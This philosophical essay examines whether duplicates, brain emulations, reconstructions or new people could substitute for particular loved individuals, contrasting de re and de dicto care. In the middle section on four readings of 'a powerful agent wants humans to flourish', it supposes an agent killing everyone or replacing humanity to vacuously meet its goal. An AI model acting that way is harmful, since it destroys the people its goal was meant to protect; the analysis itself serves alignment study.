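# De re and de dicto care: whether copies or recreations can substitute for particular people

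## The question and the ideas it depends on

Someone can care about a particular person, or can care that there be a person of a certain kind. Philosophers call the first *de re* care (about the thing) and the second *de dicto* care (about what is said). The difference rarely matters in ordinary life, because there is only one candidate for either kind of care. It matters when somebody can offer a substitute, whether that is a copy of the person, a likeness based on her letters and recordings, or another human being of the same sort.

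Grau's *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* (2004) illustrates the difference with a swap involving two friends, whom we can call Anna and Ben. Anna is about to leave for another planet, exactly like Earth, where she will continue with her plans and presumably do just as well at them. Ben will never have contact with her again. In her place he will find a duplicate, made just before she leaves and exactly like her in body and mind at that moment. The duplicate will take over Anna's job and other responsibilities. Unlike a clone, which would share only Anna's genes, the duplicate has her voice, her sense of humour and what seem to it to be memories of Ben.

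Grau expects most people to find the prospect of such a swap disturbing and to feel that something valuable to them would be gone, though it is hard to say what Ben has lost. Anna is alive and her life goes no worse than it would have gone, so he has little to grieve over on her behalf. None of her qualities is missing from his life, and he would not have noticed the swap if nobody had told him. Grau then reverses the case. If Ben were the one leaving, and Anna shrugged at the news because she would still have a Ben, that would be a kind of insult, and Ben might well wonder whether she had ever loved him.

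Grau uses the case against Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician and philosopher, who argued that people love only qualities and never a person. In Pascal's example, a man loves a woman for her beauty, and his love ends when smallpox destroys her beauty without killing her. Pascal thought the same was true of love for her judgment or her memory. If he was right, Ben would be indifferent to the swap, because the duplicate has every quality that Anna has. Ben's dismay is therefore evidence against Pascal's description of how people love. It is weaker evidence about how they ought to love, which Grau treats as a separate question, since Ben might be wiser to love only qualities even though he doesn't. The dismay is also one philosopher's prediction of how people would react, and a reader who doesn't share it has less reason to be persuaded.

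### De re and de dicto care

The sentence "Nadia wants to adopt a dog from the shelter" has two readings. On the de re reading, she wants a particular dog, a brown terrier she has visited twice. On the de dicto reading, she wants a dog, but no particular one, and would rather get it from the shelter than from a breeder. If another family adopts the terrier, Nadia has lost what she wanted on the first reading, but on the second she has lost little and can choose among the dogs that remain.

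Räsänen (2023), in *Defending the de dicto approach to the non-identity problem*, explains that de re meaning picks out a specific person, while de dicto meaning picks out anyone who fits the description. He illustrates de dicto meaning with a castaway who puts a note in a bottle, promising that "you" will receive $10,000 for bringing it to his wife in New York. The castaway has nobody specific in mind, so "you" refers to whoever finds the bottle.

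De re care is care about a particular individual, whatever description fits that individual. De dicto care is care that someone fits a certain description, whoever that is. If Ben's care for Anna is de re, she remains the person he cares about even if her job, her opinions and much of her character change. If he instead cares about having a friend with exactly her current character and apparent memories, the duplicate satisfies that care because it fits the description.

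Philosophers of language developed the terms "de re" and "de dicto" mostly to sort sentences about belief. Logicians can write the two readings out formally, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* warns that the distinction has meant different things to different people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* criticizes the labels themselves, since a de dicto belief may be just as much about a thing as a de re one.

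The same encyclopedia uses an example from the philosopher Ernest Sosa to show that the wording of a report may reveal little about the attitude it describes. A commanding officer wants the shortest member of the platoon to go first tomorrow, but doesn't know who that is. The captain knows it is Smith, and can quite naturally tell him that the commanding officer wants him to go first. Yet the officer's desire was never about Smith in particular, and if a shorter recruit arrived overnight, the recruit would go first instead. So the fact that people say "Ben loves Anna", using her name, does not establish that his care is de re.

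A case that Räsänen borrows from the philosopher Caspar Hare suggests that de dicto care is neither colder than de re care nor a failure to care properly. Tess, a state safety officer, brings in tough rules on seat belts, and a year later she finds that injuries in car accidents have become less severe. A critic objects that she has made things much worse for last year's victims. Collisions depend on split-second timing, and if Tess had banned seat belts instead, most of those people would not have spent five seconds fumbling with the clip before driving off, and would have missed the accident. Even if the critic is right about the timing, the objection fails, because Tess's job was to make things better for accident victims, whoever they turned out to be, and she did. De re concern for particular drivers would not have helped her do that.

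### Two senses of "the same"

Asking whether the duplicate is the same as Anna is ambiguous, and the ambiguity is usually resolved by distinguishing two kinds of identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) defines two things as qualitatively identical when one exactly resembles the other, while numerical identity means that there is one thing and not two. Either can occur without the other. Anna at forty is unlike Anna at ten in almost every respect, but she is numerically the same person. Anna and her duplicate are qualitatively identical but not numerically identical, because they are exactly alike and there are two of them.

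Some philosophers treat qualitative identity as a matter of degree. In the usage of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity*, a poodle and a Great Dane have some of it because both are dogs, and two poodles will very likely have more. The stricter sense, exact likeness, is the useful one for thinking about copies, though the looser sense can describe copies that are not exact. Numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing, does not come in degrees.

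The duplicate matches Anna exactly in body and mind, but not in history. Anna met Ben years ago. The duplicate has existed for perhaps a week and has never met him, although she would sincerely say that she had. Philosophers disagree about the swap in large part because they disagree about whether that difference should matter.

The American philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced a related distinction, between types and tokens, in 1906. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, explains it with a note to his daughter: "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two words if one counts types ("remember" and "homework") and four if one counts tokens, the particular inscriptions on the paper. Similarly, three orange tabby cats are three tokens of one type. Anna and her duplicate are two tokens of the same type in every respect except their history.

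Grau uses this vocabulary to weaken Pascal's argument. People who ask what they love in a friend may feel they must choose between a bundle of qualities, which someone else might also have, and a bare something underneath the qualities, which nobody could find lovable. Grau thinks this is a false choice that comes from confusing types with tokens. Ben can love the token, Anna, who has all her qualities and so is not a bare something underneath them. Grau admits that this does not explain why it should be reasonable to be so attached to one token when another of the same type is available. Ben's reasons for loving Anna (she is funny, she is kind) seem to apply just as well to the duplicate.

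Someone whose care is de dicto may still refuse a duplicate. Grau's example is the set of guitars that Jimi Hendrix owned. One collector might want the very guitar that Hendrix played at Woodstock, while another might want any guitar that Hendrix played and happily trade one for another. Both would turn down a perfect replica. The second collector's care is still de dicto, but the replica doesn't fit the description because Hendrix never played it. Offering a duplicate is therefore a good way to test whether someone cares about more than a thing's present qualities. It is less useful for testing whether only one individual would do, which requires asking what else the person would accept.

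### Emulations, reconstructions and recreations

Anna's duplicate is perfect by stipulation, but the substitutes people discuss as real possibilities might not be. These substitutes differ mainly in how much information about the original is used to make them.

An emulation is a computer process that reproduces a particular brain's workings from a detailed scan of that brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, count a model as an emulation only if it produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. They call a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. An emulation can still be inaccurate, so a crude emulation of Anna might be a bad likeness of her.

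The technology is still a long way from copying a person like Anna. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers had complete wiring diagrams of the adult fruit fly's brain by 2025, but no method could yet record single spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. To make a wiring diagram, researchers fix the brain chemically after death and cut it into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick. If a scan of Anna had to work that way, she would have to be dead before it was made, and Ben could not console himself with the thought that she was doing well somewhere else.

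A reconstruction is a being built to match a particular person using records such as writings, recordings and testimony, without a brain scan. Zanichelli and colleagues describe what amounts to a simple example, a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But the diary contains far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it. A great many different minds could have written the same diary, so something other than the record has to fill the gaps. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up a plausible one, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

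Recreation is the loosest of these ideas. It means making humans or human-like beings after the originals are gone, whether or not the makers try to match particular people. If they work from records of Anna and try to match her, the result is also a reconstruction. But suppose humanity died out and a later civilisation grew a new population from stored human genomes. The new people might be healthy, clever and kind, but none of them need correspond to Anna or anyone else who had ever lived.

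None of these definitions specifies who the resulting being is. Zanichelli and colleagues set aside questions of consciousness and personality preservation. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that even if an emulation of someone's brain is conscious, it does not follow that the emulation is that person, in the sense that someone is the same person from one second to the next. The emulation might be that person, but showing this takes a further argument.

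### Three positions

One position is that only the original will do, because even if a copy of Anna is excellent company, it is somebody else, and Ben has still lost Anna. Another is that a duplicate is as good as the original, because everything worth caring about in Anna carries on in the duplicate. The third is that it matters only that there are people of the right kind, so someone quite unlike Anna in detail could take her place by being at least as good as she was.

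This last view has a long history. In Plato's *Symposium*, the priestess Diotima teaches that human beings love only the good. Grau takes this to imply that a beloved is a container for goodness, and that anyone who holds as much of it could take the beloved's place.

The positions concern what care is directed at, which does not by itself settle whether a given substitute is acceptable. Suppose two people agree that only the original will do. One believes that a good enough emulation of Anna would be Anna, continuing in a new medium. The other believes it would be a different person who knew a great deal about her. They care about Anna in the same way, but they will disagree about whether to run the emulation. Someone who thinks a duplicate is as good as the original doesn't need to resolve that disagreement and can ask only how closely the emulation resembles Anna, while a follower of Diotima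 would not need it to resemble her at all.

The question arises in several otherwise unrelated settings. It arises in love, and more sharply in grief, where a mourner may wonder whether anything technology could give back would be the person who died. Owners who clone a pet also face it, among them the family of a dog called Missy, whose case Grau discusses. Choices about future children raise it as well. Before conception there is no particular child to care about, but Räsänen argues that parents still have obligations to their child, "whoever she or he will be". Hare (2007), in *Voices from another world*, had already argued that the interests of people who never come to exist can bear on whether an act was right. The question also arises in the debate over what an AI that cared slightly about humans would preserve. The possibilities raised in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*,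 the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, include a version of humanity that the AI has edited to suit its own tastes.

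## What each kind of care would accept

The sentence "I want a sloop" has the same two readings as the one about Nadia and the dog. *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (Quine, 1956) contrasts wanting a certain sloop (a sailing boat with one mast) with wanting "mere relief from slooplessness". Some languages mark the difference in their grammar. In Quine's Spanish example, someone looking for *un perro que habla* has a particular talking dog in mind, while someone looking for *un perro que hable* would accept any dog that talks.

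Logicians can write the two meanings like this:

- ∃x(x is a sloop ∧ I wish that I have x)
- I wish that ∃x(x is a sloop ∧ I have x)

The symbol ∃x means "there is something, call it x, such that", and ∧ means "and". The philosopher S. Marc Cohen (2008) observes that the two lines seem to differ only in scope, meaning how much of the sentence ∃x governs. In the first line, ∃x is outside the wish, so the wish must be about a sloop that actually exists. In the second, ∃x is inside the wish, so someone could have that wish even if there were no sloops.

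### Four readings of one sentence

Suppose a powerful agent wants humans to flourish. This claim has at least four readings, which differ greatly in what would satisfy the agent. In the formulas below, W[…] means that the agent wants the bracketed statement to be true. Hx means that x is human, and Fx means that x flourishes. ∀x means "for every x", → means "if … then", and a names one person.

- (a) W[∃x(Hx ∧ Fx)]. The agent wants at least one human to flourish.
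- (b) W[∀x(Hx → Fx)]. The agent wants every human to flourish, whoever the humans turn out to be.
- (c) W[Fa], and likewise for every other living person. The agent wants Anna to flourish, wants Ben to flourish, and so on, with a separate want for each of them.
- (d) W[∀x(x is actually a human alive now → Fx)]. The agent wants everyone who is in fact alive today to flourish, whether or not it knows who they are.

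One contented human would satisfy reading (a), even if everyone else were starving, and that human could be someone not yet born.

Reading (b) sounds far more generous, but it would be satisfied if there were no humans. In standard logic, "if Hx then Fx" is false only of something that is human and doesn't flourish. So ∀x(Hx → Fx) is equivalent to ¬∃x(Hx ∧ ¬Fx), which means that no human fails to flourish (¬ means "not"). If there are no humans, the formula is vacuously true, just as a teacher with no pupils can truthfully report that all her pupils passed. An agent that wanted only (b) could therefore satisfy it by killing everyone, or by killing only the people who weren't flourishing. Few people who say they want every human to flourish would accept that, presumably because they also want there to be humans. Adding that condition, ∃xHx, rules out extinction but doesn't protect anyone in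 particular, since a new population that flourished would meet both conditions.

Reading (c) is the de re one, and it depends on "a" being a name. If the agent merely wanted the mayor to flourish, whoever that was, someone else could take Anna's place by winning an election. In his 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke calls a term a rigid designator if it picks out the same individual in every possible situation in which that individual exists. He argues that names such as "Nixon" are rigid, since nobody else could have been Nixon. A description such as "the US President in 1970" is not rigid, because Hubert Humphrey might have been President then. The philosopher Robert Kraut has since used rigid designation to describe love.

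Reading (d) contains no names and, like (b), begins with "for every x". It differs from (b) because of the words "actually" and "now". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Propositions* describes a man called David, who has Paul on his right and Charles on his left. If Paul and Charles had swapped places, "the person on David's right" would have picked out Charles. "The person actually on David's right" would still have picked out Paul, because "actually" refers to how things really are. "Now" does much the same for time. Together the two words fix a list of people, which can't include someone born next year, even if she is human and happy.

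This works only if x ranges over everyone on the list, including those who have since died. If it ranged only over people who still exist in the outcome, (d) would become vacuously true once everyone on the list was dead, just as (b) does. To protect the people alive today, the agent must also form the want once and keep the original list, because "now" refers to a new time whenever it is used. If the agent formed the want afresh every morning, in the same words, it would have a new list every morning. People who died overnight would drop off it, and eventually the agent could be content with a population made up entirely of newcomers.

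### Three people and five outcomes

Suppose only three humans are alive: Anna, Ben and their friend Clara. The agent can bring about any of five outcomes, and in each, everyone who exists a year from now is flourishing. The agent can let the three live on. It can scan their brains, killing them in the process, and run one emulation of each. It can let them die and then build a reconstruction of each. It can replace them with new humans who resemble them no more than strangers do. Or it can leave nobody at all.

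| Outcome | (a) At least one human flourishes | (b) Every human flourishes | (c) Anna, Ben and Clara each flourish | (d) Everyone actually alive now flourishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They live on | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emulations replace them | Only if an emulation can be human | Yes | Only if each emulation is the person scanned | Only if each emulation is the person scanned |
| Reconstructions replace them | Only if a reconstruction can be human | Yes | Only if each reconstruction is the person it matches | Only if each reconstruction is the person it matches |
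| New humans replace them | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nobody is left | No | Yes, vacuously | No | No |

Every entry under (b) is a yes. The emulations satisfy (b) whether or not they are human, because if they are, they are humans who flourish, and if they aren't, there are no humans left who could fail to flourish. An agent that wanted only (b) would have no reason to prefer any of the five outcomes to the others.

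The conditional entries under (a) and (c) raise separate questions: what kind of thing an emulation is, and which individual it is. Someone might think that an emulation of Anna would be human but not Anna, or that it would be Anna but no longer human. Kripke suggests a possible connection between the two questions when he says it may be impossible for Nixon not to have been human. Anyone who believes that people are human for as long as they exist could argue that a non-human emulation can't be Anna. But that belief is a substantial claim about what people are, and the formulas don't contain it.

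### The missing premise

De re care does not by itself rule out a copy, so the table entry for that case should not be a plain "no". Ben's care is de re because he wants Anna, in particular, to flourish. If the emulation is not Anna, its flourishing is not what he wants. But whether the emulation is Anna is a separate question about personal identity, and the fact that his care is de re does not settle it.

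A remark of Kripke's shows how easy it is to assume the second premise without arguing for it. On David Lewis's theory, to say that Humphrey might have won the 1968 election is to say that in some other possible world a counterpart of Humphrey, someone sufficiently like him, does win. Kripke replies that Humphrey probably "could not care less" whether somebody else won, however much that person resembled him. This seems right as a description of de re concern. But on Lewis's theory a counterpart in another world is never Humphrey himself, so both sides agree that the winner is someone else, whereas people disagree about whether an emulation is someone other than the original person.

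Rigid designation can't supply the premise either. Kripke says that when we imagine Nixon losing the election, we don't have to work out who the imaginary loser is, because we have stipulated that he is Nixon. But we can't settle by stipulation whether a process running on a computer next year is Anna. That requires some test of sameness over time, and Kripke says he doesn't know of adequate necessary and sufficient conditions for the identity of people over time. His theory explains how the name "Anna" stays attached to Anna, but it doesn't give Ben a way to tell whether he is looking at her.

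Satisfying Ben's want is also different from satisfying Ben. Quine describes a man called Ralph who has several times glimpsed a suspicious man in a brown hat and believes he is a spy. Ralph also knows of a respectable grey-haired man, whom he once saw at the beach and believes is not a spy. Both are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Quine treats this kind of belief as a relation between Ralph, Ortcutt himself, and the attribute of being a spy. Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy, and also believes of Ortcutt that he is not, without contradicting himself, because he doesn't realise that there is only one man.

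Quine treats wishing in the same way, so (c) is best understood as wanting, of Anna, that she flourish. Someone who cares de re can fail to recognize the person they care about, or mistake something else for that person. If the emulation is Anna and is doing well, Ben has what he wanted, even if he finds it repellent and insists that his friend is dead. If it isn't Anna, he has lost her, even if its company comforts him.

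### Having someone in mind

The examples so far have assumed that Ben can have a want about Anna herself. Philosophers disagree about what that takes, and Russell (1912), in *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, set one of the strictest standards. He held that we can understand a thought only if we are acquainted with everything it consists of, meaning that we are aware of each part directly, without inference. We are acquainted with the colours and sounds we perceive, our memories, our own thoughts and feelings, general ideas such as whiteness and, probably, ourselves. We are not acquainted with physical objects or other people's minds, so Ben can think of Anna only by description, as the person responsible for certain sights and sounds. If de re care required acquaintance in Russell's sense, nobody but Anna could care about Anna de re.

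That result doesn't mean Ben should be content with the duplicate, because his description mentions *these* sights and sounds, the ones he has actually experienced, and Anna caused them, not the duplicate. An argument by the philosopher Peter Strawson, as the Stanford Encyclopedia presents it, shows why such a link is necessary. It concerns a universe in which everything occurs twice, in two distant regions that are exactly alike. Sally is looking at Bill and thinking that he has a stain on his shirt. Far away, an identical woman is having the same thought about an identical man. Any description that uses only general qualities fits both men, yet Sally is clearly thinking about the one in front of her.

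The same argument applies to care. If an agent's wants involved only general qualities, however many, it could not care about Anna rather than an exact duplicate of her. Its wants would have to include a link to something particular. Russell thought this had to be something in one's own mind, while Strawson allowed that it could be a person one has seen.

Kaplan (1968), in *Quantifying In*, tried to say what the link to another person has to be like. He began with a case in which a fitting description is not enough. Ralph believes that there are spies and that no two of them are the same height, so he concludes that the shortest spy is a spy. That description fits someone, but Ralph has nobody in mind. There is no particular person whom he believes to be a spy, so his belief would not interest the FBI.

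Kaplan proposed that a name, which for him includes descriptions and even mental images, represents a person to Ralph when it meets three conditions. The name must denote the person, meaning that its descriptive content fits him. It must be a name *of* him for Ralph, meaning that he played a significant part in causing Ralph to acquire it. And it must be vivid enough that he is something like a leading character in the story Ralph tells himself about the world. "The shortest spy" fails the causal condition because that spy has had no effect on Ralph. "The murderer" fails the vividness condition when Sherlock Holmes first examines a victim. The phrase fits the murderer, and the murderer's actions led Holmes to use it, but Holmes is not yet in a position to arrest anybody.

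Kaplan was writing about belief, and care may not have to be equally vivid. His causal condition is the important one for copies. He points out that if twins sit separately for portraits and the two paintings come out identical, each is still a picture of the twin who sat for it. In the same way, Ben's image of Anna is of Anna, even though the duplicate fits it just as well.

The causal condition also has a less comforting implication if Anna is swapped for the duplicate and nobody tells Ben. Kaplan considers what happens if a prankster introduces Ralph to a man called Wyman under the name "Ortcutt". For Ralph, the name then becomes a name of both men, and Wyman may contribute more to it than Ortcutt does because Ralph has met Wyman in person. By the same reasoning, every year Ben spent with the duplicate would increase its contribution to his name "Anna". His care could gradually come to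 be about the duplicate as well, without his noticing.

### People known only by name or by description

Ben has known Anna for years, but people also care about strangers, and often know little more than their names. Kripke's account of names suggests that a name can be enough to refer to a particular person. Parents name a baby, friends learn the name from them, and it passes from speaker to speaker. Someone far along this chain can use "Feynman" to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, even if he can't tell Feynman apart from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann and has forgotten where he heard of either. Each speaker must intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker he got it from, so a man who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark breaks the chain. Kripke offers this as a better picture of naming rather than a complete theory.

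A chain of this kind can link a name to a person even when almost everything people believe about that person is false. Kripke gives the example of Jonah. He reports that biblical scholars generally think the story is about a real prophet, although they regard nearly all of its details as legend. If they are right, a reader who feels sorry for Jonah may be feeling sorry for that prophet. Even if a later man lived through every event in the book, that would not make him the person the name refers to.

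According to Goodman, in *Names and Singular Thought*, most philosophers who work on the subject think that being able to talk about someone is enough for having thoughts about that person in particular. One of them, Nathan Salmon, holds that someone who reads the name "Byron Mallone" on a luggage tag and speculates about Mr Mallone's travels has beliefs about Mallone himself. Goodman disagrees, and suggests that a listener may understand a remark about an unfamiliar Manuela DeNicola by thinking only of *whoever bears that name*. Goodman (2016), in *On the supposed connection between proper names and singular thought*, had already complained that the majority never explains how using a name could give someone a new ability to think about its bearer.

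The dispute about care is over what would satisfy it if a description of one person came to fit another. Suppose an aid worker sees Manuela's name on a list of missing people and hopes that she is safe. If the hope is that whoever is on that line of the list is safe, someone could fulfil it by replacing Manuela's name with that of a woman who is sitting at home, but if the hope is about Manuela, changing the list would not fulfil it. Most aid workers would surely be appalled by the change, which is some evidence that their concern is for the person herself, or at least for whoever was *actually* on the list.

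Philosophers also disagree about whether we can have beliefs about particular people we know only by description. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sally infers on general grounds that there is exactly one person at Disneyland and that whoever is there is happy. Brenda believes that the person at Disneyland is happy because she has spied on him from her hotel room. Intuitively, only Brenda has a belief about that man. Some philosophers reject this intuition and hold that any description that fits someone is enough for a belief about that person. In 1968 Kaplan took the stricter view, rejecting the idea that anyone could acquire beliefs about the first child born in the twenty-second century merely by naming that child "Newman 1". Goodman reports that by 1989 Kaplan had come to think that coining a name from a description does extend the range of things a person can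 think about.

We don't need to settle this to know whether a substitute would be acceptable. An agent that had never met or heard of anyone alive could still want everyone actually alive now to flourish. It would fail Kaplan's 1968 conditions for every one of them, yet no newcomer could satisfy that want in place of any of them. The agent would have no way to tell which people the want covered, so an impostor might easily fool it. Newman 1 is different because nobody alive today will be that child. On Kaplan's earlier view, concern for Newman 1 can only be concern for whoever is born first in that century, and such concern doesn't depend on which child that turns out to be.

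## The view that only the original will do

Philosophers who think that only the original will do usually start from love, because love seems clearly to be about a particular person. Grau (2010), in *Love and History*, builds on a 1974 passage by Robert Nozick. Nozick observed that a man may come to love a woman because of her characteristics, but he then loves her, not the characteristics. His love doesn't transfer to someone else with the same characteristics, or even to someone with more of them, and it lasts as hers change.

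Nozick called love "historical" because, like justice, it depends on what actually happened. Suppose two cyclists have identical bicycles, but one bought hers and the other stole his. Nobody could tell from the bicycles alone which cyclist has a right to keep riding. Similarly, nobody could tell which woman Ben loves by examining Anna and her duplicate. He loves the one he met years ago, and only their histories distinguish her from the other. Nozick found this puzzling and left it unexplained.

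Missy's owners seem to have cared about her differently. The wealthy, anonymous family backed a $2.3 million project to clone her. They accepted that the clone would not be Missy, but hoped that after she died they could go on loving in the new dog whatever had been lovable in her. Some critics called the family too sentimental, but Grau thinks they weren't sentimental enough, and he writes a speech of complaint for Missy to deliver. She says the family loved her even when she had a mangy coat, was annoyingly hyperactive and wasn't reliably house-trained. She asks why their love should now pass to whichever dog has her present qualities, as if she were a toaster oven that had stopped working. Grau needs to show only that this complaint would make sense coming from a person, not that a dog could deserve such consideration.

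The complaint may be unfair to the family. Missy was going to die whatever they did, and people who have lost the only dog they wanted may still prefer a dog like her to one unlike her. A more revealing test would be whether they would have traded the living Missy for the clone. If they would have refused, they loved Missy in particular, and the clone was a consolation.

### Love and proper names

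In "Love De Re" (1986), Robert Kraut compared loving a person to using a proper name, which is a rigid designator. Suppose two parents call their son Felix, Latin for "happy", because he smiles so much. If he grows up gloomy, he is still Felix, and a more cheerful baby next door doesn't become Felix. The smile explains why the boy got his name, but the name refers to the boy himself. A general word like "stapler" instead applies to anything that fits the description of a stapler. Kraut thought that love for a set of qualities resembles a general word and ought to extend to whatever has those qualities.

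Harry Frankfurt drew a similar contrast between love and charity. Bagley, in *(The varieties of) love in contemporary Anglophone philosophy*, quotes him as writing that for someone eager to help the sick or the poor, "any sick or poor person will do". A lover can't be indifferent in that way to who the beloved is. Frankfurt also imagined meeting an exact duplicate of his daughter. According to Grau, he wasn't sure how he would respond, but was sure he wouldn't decide he had been wrong to love his daughter as he did, since his love had never rested on a belief that nobody else was like her.

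The philosopher David Cockburn mocked the view that a father's love goes to whoever best fits his idea of his son. On that view, a father who didn't know his son well might discover that some other boy fitted his idea better, and that his distress at the sufferings of the boy in his own house had been a mistake.

Kraut's comparison suggests testing whether Ben would have the same attitude to a different person who had all of Anna's qualities. If he would, that is evidence that he loves the qualities and not Anna. Grau reports that the philosopher Mark Bernstein tried a similar test on himself by imagining that an indistinguishable woman was about to replace his wife. He expected to feel a tremendous loss, even though he would never notice any difference.

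For the test to work, Ben has to know about the swap. If he goes on loving the duplicate without knowing, that shows only that it fooled him. Even then, someone may refuse a duplicate but happily accept a different substitute, as the example of the collector of Hendrix's guitars showed.

Kraut's test can tell us whom Ben's love is about, but not whether the love is reasonable. In *Love, Reasons, and Replaceability*, Díez and Iacona (2021) imagine that the Capulets secretly switch Juliet for a replica during the night. Romeo's feelings might well change once he found out, but that is a fact about his psychology, and Díez and Iacona see no clear intuitive answer to whether he has reasons to love the replica. Derek Parfit accepted that people tend to prefer the original but argued that they shouldn't.

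Refusing to transfer his love also does not mean that Ben must be cold to the duplicate. He might come to like her very much. Grau objects to Ben carrying on as though nothing had happened, giving the duplicate Anna's place without caring which of them she is.

### Reasons for love and the person loved

Pascal's objection that people love only qualities still needs an answer, since Ben mentions Anna's qualities when we ask him why he loves her. The classicist Gregory Vlastos pointed out an unattractive consequence of Plato's version of this thought. Nobody is wholly good and beautiful, so anyone who loves Anna only for what is good in her loves an abstract version of her, made up of her best features, and does not love the rest of her.

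Ingmar Persson made a more careful argument in 2005. For Ben's love to be love of Anna, Anna must be its cause. But a thing causes something only because it has certain features. So Ben loves Anna because of certain features, and Persson concludes that Ben really loves those features as they occur in her, which would make her replaceable.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises. Grau, like several philosophers before him, replies that such arguments confuse the ground of love with its object. The ground is whatever explains Ben's love for Anna, such as her kindness, and the object is Anna herself. Similarly, when a court jails a man for burglary, the burglary is the ground of the punishment and the man is its object. The court may not release him and jail his identical twin instead, because the twin did not commit the burglary.

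This distinction doesn't by itself make anyone irreplaceable, because fear also has a ground and an object. In an example from Díez and Iacona, a swimmer fears the shark in front of her because it is a predator with strong jaws. The object of her fear is that shark, but she would have equally good reason to fear another shark with the same jaws. If love works like fear, Ben loves Anna, not her kindness, but he has equally good reason to love anyone else who is just as kind.

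Saunders and Stern (2023), in *The Individual as an Object of Love*, discuss a case that makes the difficulty worse. Alighieri loves Beatrice for her valuable qualities, and then meets Carmen, who has all of them and a few more. Telling Alighieri that he loves Beatrice herself doesn't help much if his reasons for loving her are even better reasons for loving Carmen. Anyone who thinks Beatrice is irreplaceable has to either say more about those reasons or argue that love doesn't need any.

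Pascal also argued from the way love fades. He described a man who no longer loves the woman he loved ten years ago, and remarked that both had changed. But love's fading doesn't show that it would transfer to someone else with the same qualities. If Anna turned cruel, Ben might well stop loving her without feeling anything for a stranger who was as kind as she used to be. Kraut accepted that "every love has its limits", and a love that would end under certain conditions can still be love for one person.

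Love also survives large changes, including changes for the worse. Persson can say that the love has moved to new qualities. Grau replies that this leaves it unclear why the love moved to those particular qualities, whereas if Ben loves Anna herself, it is no surprise that he still loves her after she changes. Sometimes people come to value a quality because of who has it. Grau mentions an Alain de Botton novel in which a man becomes smitten with the gap between his lover's front teeth, though he presumably had not been looking for that feature in a partner.

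### The wish to be loved for oneself

Amelie Rorty replied to Kraut in the same year. She started from Yeats's poem about a woman who wants someone to love her for herself alone and not for her yellow hair, and she agreed with the poem that only God could do so. In Rorty's view, people who say they want this are really worried that the love won't last, which is a reasonable worry if they were loved for their hair and it is going grey. Rorty's own ideal was a love in which each person keeps changing in response to the other. She thought a man called Louis would be "a lunatic" to love Ella at 60 exactly as he had loved her at 20.

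Grau thinks Rorty misread Kraut, partly because "rigid love" can mean at least three things. Ben's love for Anna is rigid in Kraut's sense if he loves her and not just her qualities. In the other two senses, his love is rigid if it is blind, meaning that no change in Anna could end it, or static, meaning that he wants her never to change. Rorty had good arguments against blind love and static love, but Kraut defended neither. Someone who loves only Anna's qualities has more reason to want her to stay as she is, because any change might take away what he loves.

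Grau imagines falling in love with only a month to live. He would have no long future to worry about, but he might still want his lover to love him, and not just his skill at croquet and his blue eyes. The example shows that someone can want to be loved for himself without being concerned about constancy, but not that this is common. Rorty may be right about many of the people who say they want to be loved for themselves.

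The swap separates the wishes more clearly. After Anna leaves, Ben's affection might continue steadily for fifty years, but for the duplicate. If Anna objects that this isn't the constancy she wanted, she must mean that Ben should have kept loving *her*, so she does care whom he loves after all.

Rorty also called her own account historical, as did Hugh LaFollette, who had similar doubts about rigid love. In LaFollette's example, Jane wouldn't drop her friend Sarah on meeting Ruth, who has similar traits, because Jane and Sarah share experiences and established ways of getting along. But an exact duplicate of Sarah would have copies of her memories and habits, so Jane could reminisce with the duplicate just as easily. If shared history matters only because it helps a friendship go well in the future, the duplicate is as good as Sarah. Grau answers that the past matters in its own right, not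 only for what it makes possible later.

### What makes someone irreplaceable

Anna's past may explain why her duplicate can't replace her, since the two share so much else. G. E. Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic nature, so exactly similar things have exactly the same intrinsic value. On this view, intrinsic value can't make Anna irreplaceable, because her duplicate has just as much. In Grau's example, someone treasures a child's crude drawing for its own sake and refuses to exchange it, though it may have hardly any intrinsic value.

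Niko Kolodny's explanation is that loving someone means treating your relationship with her as a reason to care about her. Ben has a long friendship with Anna and none with the duplicate, so he has a reason to care about Anna that doesn't apply to the duplicate. In support, Kolodny imagines waking up to find that your child or closest friend means nothing to you, although neither of you has changed. You would think that something had gone badly wrong with you. This suggests that a relationship, unlike a quality such as Anna's sense of humour, can make it unreasonable not to love someone.

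Bagley objects that Kolodny often gets the order of explanation backwards. Parents at a school recital enjoy the playing because the player is their child. That is fine in parents, but a violinist would feel patronised if her friends enjoyed her playing for the same kind of reason. She wants them to value the friendship because of what she is like. Saunders and Stern add that "being my wife for 30 years" is one more property, so a man who loves his wife for having it may still fail to love *her*. Díez and Iacona make the related point that although Alf and his partner Betty once painted their house together, it isn't obvious that Alf would love any other woman who had painted a house with him.

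The objection about the house depends on describing the past in general terms. Many women could fit the description "painted a house with Alf", but only Betty was there on the days that Alf remembers. If he cares about that particular past, nobody else can have it, including a duplicate made last week.

Bagley's worry is harder to answer, because Anna's character no longer seems to be part of the explanation. In *The possibility of fitting love*, Naar tries to restore it. On his view, Ben's reasons for loving Anna are her qualities as she has shown them in her relationship with him. The duplicate is just as kind as Anna, but it was Anna who was kind to Ben. Naar adds that someone who learns of a perfect replica of his beloved may be justified in feeling something less deep for the replica. Naar still has to explain why contact with a person's qualities should matter so much. If the answer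 is that contact gives Ben a better understanding of how good Anna is, it is unclear why he shouldn't apply that understanding to the duplicate, who is good in exactly the same way.

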